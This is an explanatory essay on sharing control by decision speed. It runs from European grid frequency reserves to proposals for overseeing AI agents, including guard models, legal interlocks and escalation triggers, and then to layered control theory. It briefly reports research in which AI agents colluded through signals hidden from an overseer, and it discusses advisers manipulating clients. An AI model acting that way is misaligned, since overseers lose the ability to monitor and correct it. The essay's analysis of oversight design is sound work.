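# Dividing authority by decision speed: machines for fast decisions, people for slow ones

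## What it means to divide authority by speed

Dividing authority by decision speed means sharing control between machines and people according to how long each decision can wait. Machines act alone when a decision must be made within seconds. Over minutes and days, machines do most of the calculating while people watch and correct them. Over months and years, people choose the goals and limits. Some researchers and policy writers now propose this arrangement for artificial intelligence. Engineers have used something close to it for decades, most plainly in the electricity grid.

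### How a grid keeps its balance

A grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to produce at each moment what customers use. Any gap changes the frequency of the alternating current, which in Europe should be 50 hertz (cycles a second). Too little generation lowers the frequency, too much raises it, and a large enough deviation can black out a region. Most of continental Europe shares a single frequency, and the companies that run the high-voltage lines, called transmission system operators, work together to keep it steady. They do this under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which divides the job by how fast each part has to happen.

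When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall. The heavy turbines still spinning across the continent slow the fall, and within seconds the frequency containment reserve responds. This reserve consists of power plants, batteries and some large consumers whose equipment measures the frequency on the spot and changes its output or consumption in proportion to the deviation. At a deviation of 0.2 hertz or more, half of the reserve must be active within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. The operators hold enough to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. The reserve acts without anyone's approval, before an engineer in a control room has read the alarm.

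Containment stops the fall but leaves the frequency a little off 50 hertz. To bring it back, a computer in each control area's control centre works out the area's error as ΔP + K·Δf, where ΔP is the gap between the actual and scheduled power flow across the area's borders, Δf is the frequency deviation, and K is a constant for that area. The computer sends new instructions to the plants under its command every 4 to 10 seconds, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. Each instruction depends on both the present error and the error accumulated so far, so the computer keeps adjusting until the error reaches zero. Plants have to start responding within 30 seconds. From 18 December 2024, the common European target is full output within five minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *FAT Harmonisation Survey* (2021).

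Control-room operators then order further reserves by individual instruction. The automatic and manual reserves must each reach full output within 15 minutes. Operators can share these reserves across borders through two European platforms, PICASSO for the automatic kind and MARI for the manual, and ENTSO-E (2026) reports that membership of both has grown rapidly. A slower class, replacement reserve, can take over from the others so that they are available for the next failure, though TERRE, the platform for trading it, closed on 30 December 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2026).

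The system also depends on work that takes years. The operators recalculate the containment reserve at least annually, and may size it so that it falls short no more than once in 20 years. The regulation lets the continental frequency stray more than 0.05 hertz from its target for up to 15,000 minutes a year. ENTSO-E counted 13,922 minutes in 2025, about 2.6 percent of the year. The continent exceeded the limit in 2023, mostly because of long deviations in the spring, to which Bulgaria and France contributed most. When the limit is exceeded, the operators must analyse the causes and propose remedies.

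Decisions at this level can take years. Because batteries run flat, the 2017 regulation required operators to propose how long a battery must be able to sustain its full response once the system is in trouble, between 15 and 30 minutes. In January 2026 the national regulators still had not ruled on the proposal, and ACER (2026), the EU agency that coordinates them, gave them another six months. Until they rule, the minimum is 15 minutes.

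| Part of the work | Time | Who or what acts | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment reserve | Full response within 30 seconds | Plants and batteries, on their own measurements | Fast |
| Automatic restoration | New instruction every 4–10 seconds, full effect in 5 minutes | A computer, with operators watching | Fast for each instruction, supervised for the whole run |
| Manual restoration | Full effect within 15 minutes | Control-room operators | Supervised |
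| Size of reserves, limits on deviation | A year to many years | Planners, regulators, the Commission | Strategic |

All of this describes ordinary days, which the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was not.

### The layers and their vocabulary

The *fast layer* consists of automated decisions made in milliseconds to seconds, which take effect before anyone can intervene. In the *supervised layer*, machines optimise over minutes to days while people watch and can correct them. In the *strategic layer*, people choose goals, limits and acceptable risk over months to years. The *boundary* determines which decisions belong to which layer.

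The restoration computer belongs to either the fast layer or the supervised one, depending on whether one looks at a single step or the whole sequence. It sends an instruction every few seconds, too often for anyone to check each one, but an operator can see within a minute or two if the sequence is going wrong. The same ambiguity applies to software agents.

A higher layer governs a lower one mainly through an *operating envelope*, a set of limits fixed in advance within which the lower layer may act without asking. For a battery in the containment reserve, the envelope is an agreed amount of power and an agreed response to each deviation in frequency. *Escalation* means passing a decision up to a slower layer with more authority. For example, on the continental grid, the operators of a control block (one or more control areas) must order changes directly from power stations and consumers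 once the block's error has exceeded 750 megawatts for more than 30 minutes and they do not expect help from their neighbours' reserves to fix it.

A *safe default* is what the system does while it waits for a decision from a higher level. The containment reserve keeps supplying power until the deviation ends or the battery is empty, and the battery's 15 minutes matter because they give the slower steps time to act. For reserves shared across borders, the European Commission's regulation requires a fallback that cuts the exchange to zero or to a level that the operators know to be secure.

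An *automatic pause* is a preset trigger that halts a fast process so that people can look at it; stock exchanges call theirs circuit breakers. *Takeover time* is how long a person needs to resume control after the machine signals them to, so a supervisor who needs two minutes can't protect against a failure that takes one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Timescale separation* means that one layer settles much faster than the layer above changes its instructions. Where it holds, engineers can often show that the whole stack is stable.

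Writers on automation also describe the human role by its place relative to a loop. A person *in the loop* approves each action, as with manual reserve, where nothing moves until an operator orders it. This suits decisions that can wait, so it fits the slow end of the supervised layer and, in the plainest sense, the strategic layer, where people make the decisions themselves. A person *on the loop* watches and can intervene, which is the normal role in the supervised layer. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews results, which is all anyone can do in the fast layer. "Over the loop" is the least settled term, and some policy documents use it for a supervisor who can step in. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) instead sorts oversight by time into review after the fact, intervention while an action is under way, and continuous monitoring of the whole system.

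### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers adopted layered control because a large plant is too much for one controller to handle. In a hierarchical control system, commands pass down a tree of controllers and measurements pass up. Each level plans over a longer interval than the one below and generally doesn't intervene in the individual decisions of the controllers below it. A factory is the usual example, with sensors and valves at the bottom, supervisory computers and operators' screens in the middle, and production scheduling at the top.

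Supervisory control, a term that owes much to the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, adds the human operator to the theory. In Sheridan's definition, operators program a computer intermittently and receive information from it continually, while the computer closes the control loop with the process. Sheridan worked on remote manipulators, where signal delay makes direct steering clumsy because the operator sees late pictures and corrects errors that have already changed. If a computer at the manipulator handles the time-critical feedback, the delay only limits how quickly the operator can assign tasks. The same argument applies to any process faster than human reactions, except that the delay comes from the person instead of the signal.

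The US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built the layers into machines. Its Real-time Control System began in the mid-1970s with Anthony Barbera's work on a robot arm. The design for an experimental factory in the early 1980s had eight levels, from the servo that moves a joint up to the whole facility, and the engineers built six of them. James Albus, who led much of the work, later gave the rule of thumb that the planning horizon grows about tenfold with each level up. The engineering explains why slow levels should command fast ones, but it doesn't settle whether people or machines should occupy the upper levels.

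Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who began studying the Glacier Metal Company in London in the late 1940s, ranked jobs by the time span of their decisions. He defined this as the length of the longest task the holder must carry out on their own judgement before a superior can tell whether it went well. That may be a day or a week for a machinist and twenty years for the head of a very large company. Jaques later set fixed borders between ranks at three months and at one, two, five, ten and twenty years, and argued that people differ in how far ahead they can work. Much of the supporting evidence came from Jaques and his collaborators, and the fixed borders are hard to accept without independent evidence.

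Jaques's measure is still useful because it is based on how long a mistake takes to come to light, whereas grid engineers measure how much time remains before someone has to act. An order that takes a second to give can take years to show its harm, and a scheme that considers only the time left to act will classify it as a fast decision.

### Three questions that software agents make urgent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task through a chain of actions such as reading files, running code or sending messages. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that the deployment of agents increased sharply in 2025 and that their autonomy also rose. People cannot approve every step when agents take so many steps so quickly. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents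 often deal with other agents, and that the usual emergency tools, a kill switch or a rollback to an earlier state, may not work because some actions cannot be undone.

On a power grid, physics settles part of where the boundary between machine and human decisions should fall. The 2017 regulation gave containment reserves 10 seconds to respond in Britain, 15 in Ireland and 30 on the continent, because frequency changes faster on smaller grids. Yet it also let British and Irish operators ask to do without automatic restoration if they could show that it would cost more than it was worth, so a cost-benefit study could move the same task from a computer to a person. Physics offers even less help with AI agents. A battery responds to one number with one kind of action, which is easy to reverse. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) lists requirements,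 design, implementation and testing among the things that coding agents now decide. These are long decisions by Jaques's measure, but agents make them at the speed of the fast layer.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, divides authority by reversibility instead. Some defensive actions, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data, cannot wait for a person. The paper therefore proposes that an accountable person authorise a class of actions in advance, all of them reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes these actions at full speed and people audit them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if it cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it. This rule is strict, and it has a drawback whenever the forbidden action would have been the right one.

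The second question is who sets the boundary. The grid is an unusually public case. The Commission wrote the main numbers into law, the operators agree the details among themselves, and national regulators rule on their proposals. The arrangements for AI agents are less settled. *AI Agents Under EU Law* envisages automation limits that the deployer, the organisation using the agent, adjusts to its own tolerance for risk. The deployer, which gains from speed, would then also decide how much speed is safe.

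On the grid, a decision passes from one layer to another when one of a few measured quantities crosses a threshold. One number can seldom capture an agent's problems, so software designers combine several triggers. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), review can start at a checkpoint written into the specification, when an uncertain agent requests it, or when the program coordinating the agents detects odd behaviour or mounting cost. The action then stops, a reviewer receives the context and decides, and work resumes accordingly. Reviews get worse when reviewers face too many requests or have too little time for each. *Deliberate Pacing* points out that a person interrupted too early may not yet have enough information to judge.

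Even a well-timed request needs someone able to answer it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a capable system erodes the abilities that oversight requires, so people can step in less reliably as automation improves. Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee their AI, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify this oversight. Machines then also fill part of the human role in the supervised layer.

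## The proposals for AI and how they differ

The proposals differ mainly in how they deal with machines that act faster than people can judge. Some would slow the machines down at the most dangerous points. Others would write human judgment into rules that software applies at machine speed. A few would change neither speed and have AI prepare the material people use to decide. Engineers have built and timed several designs for software agents, but most of the broader schemes have not been put into practice.

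### Machines prepare the options, people choose

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the case for human control of strategy in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that advanced AI could come as many services, each performing a bounded task, instead of one agent pursuing its own goals. A service that drafts plans can pass them to a person without carrying them out.

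Drexler leaves missile defence, vehicle control and high-frequency trading to machines. He calls these decisions tactical and accepts that competition will push people to automate them, because a competitor who insists on human control may lose. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, are less urgent and often depend on criteria that nobody can state precisely. A strategy guides action over a long period, so choosing a good one matters more than choosing quickly.

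Drexler's main argument is that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. Suppose an AI system would pick plan A. If it shows a leader plan A beside B and C, with the expected costs, benefits and risks of each, the leader can still pick A and loses only the time it takes to read them. Handing over the choice would save only that time, and the system might choose things that people don't want. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forcibly removes them.

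People can choose a strategy slowly and still respond fast, because the strategy can include instructions for swift action. American planners have revised US nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for immediate counterstrikes. The strategy then sets the limits for fast decisions. Drexler thinks that events demanding a superhumanly quick change of strategy will be rare, especially for leaders who have had good advice. In such an event, a leader could scan a menu of options and make a "quick, gut choice", or could have approved in advance a strategy that allows great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. Drexler hopes that people will choose among excellent options "deliberated at a human pace".

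Drexler applies similar reasoning to AI research, where competitors might gain speed by removing people. *Participation* means acting inside the research loop, which can slow it. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results, and *monitoring* means watching information flows, resource use and new capabilities so that someone can intervene. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so people could oversee the research without slowing it.

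This assumes that research doesn't directly affect the world until someone builds applications from it, which looks less plausible than it did in 2019. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the state is right, a model can do harm before anyone turns it into a product.

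### Whether competition hands strategy to machines

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the report with Drexler, replied in January 2019 in *Comments on CAIS*, named after Drexler's "comprehensive AI services". Ngo thought AI would replace people because it was more efficient, even where speed was not a reason to replace them. He argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. He expected narrow systems then to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

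The report's answer is that leaders will want to keep their power. This is more convincing for a head of state than for a chief executive, whom a board can dismiss. Drexler also acknowledges that leaders may lose power because more powerful people stop trusting them. And if companies that let machines choose strategy outgrow the rest, cautious leaders will keep their authority over a shrinking share of the economy.

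How strong this pressure becomes depends on how much time and money it takes to have a person decide. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on software that revises itself, divides software decisions into four levels, from design, which takes months, down to actions that running code takes in nanoseconds to milliseconds. Less frequent decisions have higher stakes, so slow, expensive deciders are practical only at or near the design level. People still make the design decisions, but they already share the next level, where decisions take days, with AI agents. This supports Drexler on choices that a company makes once a year, and Ngo on the much larger number of intermediate choices that carry out a strategy.

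Those smaller choices can also commit the people above them. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of United Nations University, gives a military example in the university's *The Politics of Speed* (2026). One country's AI estimates a 70 percent chance that a rival will attack and moves forces into a defensive stance. The rival's AI interprets the stance as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the first forecast. The two countries can come close to war without any leader choosing it. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) describes a slower version in which a chief executive sets the strategy but an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that no one reviews, so the executive's authority becomes nominal.

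Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, proposes that AI systems carry out bounded tasks with defined authority and resources, and that assessments of the results feed back into the plans. This could catch the drift Rohde describes, if someone reads the assessments in time to change the plans. It does less about Marwala's spiral, because two countries' systems can escalate together while each stays within its own limits. To prevent this, a limit would have to cover the interaction between the systems, for instance by barring a system from moving forces based on a forecast alone.

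Rivals can also shorten the time people have to decide. Marwala writes that adaptive algorithms now compress military decisions that once took hours of deliberation into seconds or less. Drexler's "gut choice" is a weak answer, since a leader who picks from a machine-written list within a minute is hardly deliberating. Approving a flexible strategy beforehand is better, because people can think it through while they still have time. During the crisis, though, a machine has to interpret what they approved, and the more flexible the strategy is, the more the machine decides.

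In the *Framework* essay, Drexler tries to remove the reason for haste by arguing that AI could expand the world's resources so much that fighting over shares would make little sense. He assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm. If the total grows a thousandfold, the gain is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Raising one's share from 50 to 90 percent adds only ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.6, so a rival would be foolish to risk the expansion for a larger share. Drexler concedes that abundance alone does not bring security, so he also proposes defensive systems deployed at large scale and negotiated ways for rivals to check on one another without giving up all their secrets. The argument has some force, but it makes a human pace in strategy depend on an arrangement between rivals, which does not protect a country that slows down alone.

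The objection I find hardest to answer is that, in Drexler's arrangement, AI systems create the options and the leader selects from them. This partly reverses the order in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, where each decision selects from possibilities that a higher level created. The leader can ask for other plans or reject them all, but has to know that something is missing.

Drexler's answer concerns how developers train the adviser. Suppose a client follows advice *a* with probability *p(a)*, that the expected result is *V(a)* if the client follows it, and that it is *V₀* otherwise. An adviser that developers optimise for results will maximise

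*p(a)·V(a) + (1 − p(a))·V₀*.

Whenever *V(a)* exceeds *V₀*, the adviser can raise its score by persuading the client, because that raises *p(a)*, the probability that the client accepts the advice. Drexler would optimise only *V(a)*, the result if the client follows the advice. The probability of acceptance then no longer affects the score, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. Drexler would also have advisers offer several options, none worse than another in every respect, so that people weigh the costs and benefits themselves.

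This removes one motive for manipulation, but it does not ensure that the menu includes every plan worth considering or that the estimates of *V* are right. Drexler also concedes that competition may reward the wrong advisers, because developers can profit from advice that appeals to users whether or not it is good. Competition could therefore weaken human control of strategy even if leaders kept the final choice.

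In the later essay he adds that several models should compete to propose plans, while others look for problems and explain the trade-offs to the people choosing. Competition should make it harder to rig the options, though only if the models' errors differ. Blycha and colleagues cite research showing that language models recognised their own outputs and scored them above those of other models, and that AI agents colluded through signals hidden from an overseer. Drexler relies on diverse training and restricted communication between models to prevent this.

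Evidence on how fast institutions adopt AI is only loosely relevant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas, drawing on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Decisions about individuals are a poor guide to strategic ones, because institutions make them in large numbers, so automating them saves more. I think Drexler is mostly right that speed gives leaders little reason to give up strategic choices. His case is weaker on cost, and weaker still on whether the choices leaders keep will be the ones that matter.

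### Lundblad's two economies

Nicklas Lundblad, who writes the newsletter Unpredictable Patterns, draws on the philosophy of time to propose a similar division. In *The Great Bifurcation of Time* he observes that computers speed up largely because engineers shorten the distances that signals travel, whereas a broken bone still takes about six weeks to heal. He thinks some institutions have a natural tempo too, and that a court working in microseconds would no longer deliver justice. He concludes that people need not compete with machines on speed. They can work in a *judgment economy*, where they deliberate, weigh values and deal with one another, while computers run an *action economy* of well-defined tasks.

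AI mediates between the two. Lundblad compares it to a step-down transformer, which reduces high voltage to a level a household can use. His main example is a doctor interviewing a patient. While they talk, an AI system searches the records, checks recent research and simulates treatments. At a natural pause, it shows the doctor the few results that matter. Similarly, an investment adviser learns what a client wants while trading software executes the orders in microseconds.

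Lundblad divides authority by type of work and leaves escalation to the mediating software, which sorts what needs attention now from what can wait. Electricity grid operators, by contrast, know in advance which deviation will require them to act. The doctor in Lundblad's example sees what the software selects, and the most serious failure would be a withheld warning. Lundblad recognises the danger and asks who controls the settings of these interfaces, but does not answer. He also concedes that some judgments are quick and some actions slow, so judgment does not match neatly with slowness. He calls the framework a rough sketch and reports no test of it.

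### Slowing the machines

Marwala proposes *deliberate friction*, meaning extra validation steps in diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command. Marwala also proposes limiting how quickly a model can update itself without human oversight. Auditable records, like an aircraft's black box, would show afterwards what a system did. In key geopolitical situations, a *human buffer* would keep people in or on the loop so that machines could not escalate by themselves.

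The retraining limit addresses a problem that approving individual actions would miss. If a military model learns from each day's satellite images and intercepted signals, its behaviour can change between reviews even though no one has altered its instructions. The limit gives people time to examine the new version before it acts.

Marwala also shows that the choice of hardware can determine the boundary between machine and human decisions before anyone debates it. A system in a central data centre is easier to audit, but a three-second delay in reaching the server can be critical against a hypersonic missile or a cyberattack. Software on drones and ships reacts at once but is harder to oversee. If AI inside a missile makes an error, nobody can correct it in mid-flight, so the human buffer has to come before launch.

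Marwala's article describes a general approach more than a specific design. It gives no durations, whereas another proposal sets a five-second minimum for lethal decisions, and it gives no thresholds at which a person must take over. It also doesn't explain why a country would accept friction if its rivals did not. Drexler's proposals for verification are one possible answer.

### Fast and slow paths for software agents

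Software engineers face a smaller version of the problem many times a minute. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that putting every step of an AI agent through a control system makes the agent less safe, because the delays add up, one failure can stop everything, and teams under pressure quietly bypass the checks. The article proposes a *fast path* for most work, where an agent may search approved data, use permitted tools and take reversible reasoning steps without asking. The agent moves to a *slow path* when it would affect outside systems or users, read sensitive data, use a tool in a new way, or go from advising to acting.

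The control system monitors everything but seldom stops the agent. When the agent's behaviour starts to drift, the system may remove some of its tools, narrow its searches or send its work for human review. These measures limit what the agent can do while it keeps working. The article says that production systems work this way but gives no data. I doubt that slow paths would be as rare as it assumes, because affecting outside systems and users is most of the job for an agent that answers customers or books travel.

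The slower path need not include a person. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains and times a system in which an AI model watches other AI agents and decides at each update whether to intervene. That decision takes less than 0.3 seconds, including about 0.2 seconds to read the context. If the model intervenes, it spends 30 seconds generating about 1,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and instructions. This design greatly reduces the time needed to oversee every update, but the slower reasoning is still done by a machine and is not human supervision. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes some older robot designs in which the slow planning layer, the middle executive layer and the fast reactive layer can also all be software.

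*Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) gives the most formal version. Two of its four layers act on every request an agent makes. The third combines three measures of deviation over a window of consecutive requests into a score between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The fourth uses that score over a longer period to decide how to divide an allocation. The design measures time mostly by counting requests, which suits software whose pace varies. All four layers are automatic, so people would have to work above them, choosing the weights and the rules.

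*Safety Sentry* (2026) describes a guard model that reviews each step an agent proposes and decides whether the agent should execute it, ask a person or refuse. In a test on 277 steps, a review took 1.57 seconds, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work on a step. Another guard model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, took 0.15 seconds but returned only "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry's model also gives a reason and, when a person is needed, a question for them to answer, which could spare them from reconstructing the whole situation. The review time does not include the person's reply, which is likely to take far longer.

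### Governance at machine speed

Wolfgang Rohde, who directs the AiSuNe Foundation, argues in *Delegation Without Living Governance* that rules fixed before a system runs are necessary but not enough, because legislators cannot foresee what an agent will decide two years later, and an investigation completed two years after the event cannot undo it. To supplement fixed rules, he proposes a *Governance Twin*, a separate system that runs beside the AI, monitors sequences of decisions for drift and lets people intervene before the outcome. Regulators or independent bodies could run it, or the law could require one in critical systems. His proposal does not go as far as having AI regulators act for the public.

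Reviewing sequences of decisions has a clear advantage, because a thousand decisions may each be defensible and still together produce an outcome nobody wanted. Rohde does not say how much drift should trigger an alert, or how someone would intervene in a process that finishes within milliseconds. The Twin could help with a problem that builds over hours. To act within the fast layer, it would need its own authority to stop the system, but Rohde describes it as a channel for people's intervention, without direct command. He presents it as a concept and reports no test.

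In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked in financial technology, gives software more authority. His team ran a messaging platform that delivered two million notices a second across 47 markets, but each new algorithm took weeks of legal review. He proposes *autonomic governance*, in which programs enforce rules people set in advance. The programs check whether an algorithm meets local requirements before it runs, quarantine suspicious payments and suspend trading in a cryptocurrency when they detect manipulation.

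Chandel says that his team has deployed such systems and processed billions in value with better reliability than manual review, though the article gives no figures for the comparison. A reader objected that this puts the regulator inside the thing it regulates. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, that he meant routine compliance and not decisions about crime or medical coverage, and that a system facing a high-stakes case should stop and call a person. His reply leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because weeks of review may reflect real disagreement about what a rule requires, which faster enforcement doesn't resolve.

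Checks can be very fast. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes a system in which every action must pass through the governing software to take effect. The median governed execution took 0.23 milliseconds, and 99 percent finished within 1.77 milliseconds. These figures come from the paper's test of its own system on a particular setup, and they don't show whether an organisation has written the right rules.

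Blycha and colleagues deal with that difficulty in the most detail. The person legally responsible for an AI agent may have to answer for far more actions than anyone could read. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), that person decides in advance what the agent may do and sets this out in a legal document that software can apply. Before the agent acts, a program called the *legal interlock* checks the proposed act against the document and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, forward or escalate. Only escalated acts take up the person's attention. Blycha and colleagues compare this person to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares, and to whom the law can fairly attribute the resulting trades.

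Rules written in advance leave things out. The AULA proposal borrows an example of an agent that runs an online business profitably by dubious means. The agent could stay under a spending ceiling and deal only with approved companies while misleading customers about prices. AULA adds a second program that judges acts against standards written in ordinary language, and the interlock escalates an act that satisfies the precise rule but appears to violate the standard. It also compares each agent with its expected pattern of behaviour and can narrow the agent's authority before it breaks a rule.

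The proposal also includes safeguards for tired reviewers. The interlock raises each escalation, so the agent can't invent one or route around it, and approval permits only the exact act that the reviewer saw. If escalations become too frequent, the agent loses some of its authority or a second person must approve. The system records each decision with the name of the person who made it. These measures don't make the reviewer think harder, and the proposal acknowledges that its design doesn't cover the quality of human judgment.

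AULA's boundary can move over time. The plan is to train a model on the responsible person's past decisions. The model could deny an act, narrow the agent's authority or require further approval, but could never grant more than the legal document allows. If the person keeps approving the same kind of act, the model can propose an amendment, and once the person accepts it, the interlock will stop asking for approval of those acts. This is a sensible way to reduce interruptions, but a reviewer who approves everything out of fatigue could also prompt the model to propose fewer checks.

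AULA combines several safeguards. If three of them each miss one unlawful act in ten, and they fail independently, about one act in a thousand gets past all three. Shared weaknesses would raise that figure, so AULA proposes using different models and organisations, including the other party to a transaction, which would make its own check. It plans simulations to measure the effect and lists empirical validation among its open questions.

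### Oversight that follows risk

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. The principle combines approval of particular actions, live monitoring, review in batches and AI-assisted oversight. How closely people watch depends on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and the report gives speed as the reason they cannot approve everything. Under the Singapore government's own framework, which the report cites, people should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

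Developers build the controls, and the organisations that deploy agents choose how to use them. These organisations can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. AULA also allows a reliable agent more freedom, but a named person must amend the agent's legal authority to grant it. Under the Singapore principle, performance data can support relaxing the requirements, which raises the question of whether a good record on ordinary tasks is evidence about rare and serious ones.

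Companies have built versions of this into products, slowing the machine only where a mistake would matter most. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve an action or hand control back so the person can change the action.

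### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Machines act alone on | People keep | Who draws the boundary | What triggers escalation | Approach to speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Tactical moves, within approved strategies | Choice among strategic options | Senior decision-makers | Events outside the approved strategy | Each keeps its own pace | Argument only |
| Lundblad | Well-defined tasks | Judgment | Unsettled | An AI mediator decides what to show and when | Each keeps its own pace | Rough sketch |
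| Marwala | Routine fast operations | Control of escalation in key situations | Not specified | Validation steps, without stated thresholds | Slows machines | Proposal only |
| O'Reilly | Bounded, mostly reversible steps | Some reviews on the slow path | System architects | Irreversible acts, outside effects, sensitive data, new tool use | Slows selected actions | Said to be in use, no data |
| *Learning to Steer* | Both quick and slow oversight | No role in the loop itself | A trained model | The model's own judgment at each update | Speeds up oversight | Built and tested |
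| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Steps the guard approves or refuses | Answers to the guard's questions | The guard model | An "ask" ruling | Speeds up review, pauses for people | Built and tested |
| Chandel | Routine compliance | Rules and high-stakes cases | People who write the rules | Complex or high-stakes cases | Speeds up governance | Said to be in use, no detailed data |
| Rohde | Operational decisions | Intervention while a sequence is under way | Not specified | Drift, without a stated threshold | Speeds up governance | Concept only |
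| AULA | Acts the legal document settles | Drafting, amendments and escalated acts | The responsible person, within the law | Rules that reserve an act for a person, or a conflict with a broader standard | Speeds up governance | Design, not yet validated |
| Singapore Consensus principle | Lower-risk actions, more as reliability grows | Decisions at set points, monitoring and review | Developers and deployers | Risk, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, user limits | Slows selected actions | Versions in commercial products |

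## Control theory: when layers of different speed work together

Most of the proposals for AI assume that a slow decision-maker can guide a fast one without the two interfering with each other. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course by measuring and correcting its errors, gives conditions under which this works. It also explains why two layers are useful. A single layer that was both fast and accurate would be simpler, but speed and accuracy usually compete for the same resources.

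### Steering over bumps

Mountain bikers must handle bends in the trail, which they can see coming, and at the same time bumps, which they feel only when the front wheel hits them. Their vision is precise but slow, while their arm reflexes are fast but imprecise. Nakahira, Liu, Sejnowski and Doyle used a video game to study these two tasks in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed–accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2021). Four people turned a steering wheel to follow a winding trail, to hold their course against bumps, or to do both at once.

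If the nervous system runs a separate control loop for each task and adds their commands at the muscles, the error in the combined task should be about the sum of the errors in the separate ones. Nakahira and colleagues found this to be roughly true, with a correlation of 0.57. Players reacted to a change in the trail after about 1,000 milliseconds and to a bump after about 367, and these delays hardly changed when they did both tasks at once, as expected if the two loops run side by side. With only four players and a loose fit, the experiment makes the two-loop account plausible but is weak evidence that the errors add exactly.

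### Why a mixed pair does better

The theory starts with a single loop. Let *x* be the rider's distance from the trail. At every time step a disturbance of at most 1 pushes *x* up or down, and the controller applies a correction. Suppose the error can grow as large as *X*. A controller that sends *R* bits per step can choose among 2^R corrections, which lets it shrink the error to *X*/2^R before the next disturbance adds up to 1. The largest error that can persist therefore satisfies *X* = *X*/2^R + 1, which gives *X* = 1 + 1/(2^R − 1). The 1 is the push that got through before any correction. If a correction takes *T* steps to arrive, *T* pushes get through, and the worst error becomes

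T + 1/(2^R − 1).

The two terms are the error caused by delay and the error caused by imprecise signals. An animal can't simply reduce both, because a nerve has limited space. If every fibre is half as thick, signals take twice as long and each fibre carries half as much information, but four times as many fibres fit into the same cross-section, so the whole nerve carries twice as much. The information rate R and the delay T are therefore related by R = λT, where λ measures how much space and energy the body devotes to the nerve. Nakahira and colleagues tested the two terms by delaying the steering wheel's effect on the screen, by making it coarser, and by doing both. The players' errors agreed with the theory.

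With one loop for the bumps and another for the trail, the worst error is

(Tₗ + Tᵢ + 1/(2^Rₗ − 1))·ε + 1/(2^Rₕ − 1).

Tₗ is the signalling delay of the lower, reflex layer, in time steps, and Tᵢ is the remaining delay in the reflex loop, such as the time taken to sense the bump and move the muscles. The lower layer can send Rₗ = λTₗ bits per step and the higher layer Rₕ = λTₕ, where Tₕ is the higher layer's signalling delay. ε is the size of the largest bump, on a scale where the largest bend in the trail is 1.

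The planner's delay, Tₕ, adds no error of its own as long as it is shorter than Tₐ, the warning the rider gets by seeing each bend ahead, because the correction still arrives on time. The planner can therefore be slow, up to the length of the warning, and use the time to be accurate. If the warning is too short, the supplement to the paper *Diversity enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* adds the whole shortfall, Tₕ − Tₐ, to the error.

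Take λ = 0.1, Tᵢ = 10, ε = 0.1 and a warning of more than 40 steps. The formula gives these rounded values:

| Reflex delay Tₗ | Planner delay Tₕ | Error from bumps | Error from the trail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.71 | 3.13 | 4.84 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.28 | 0.77 | 3.05 |
| 40 | 40 | 5.01 | 0.07 | 5.07 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.71 | 0.07 | 1.78 |

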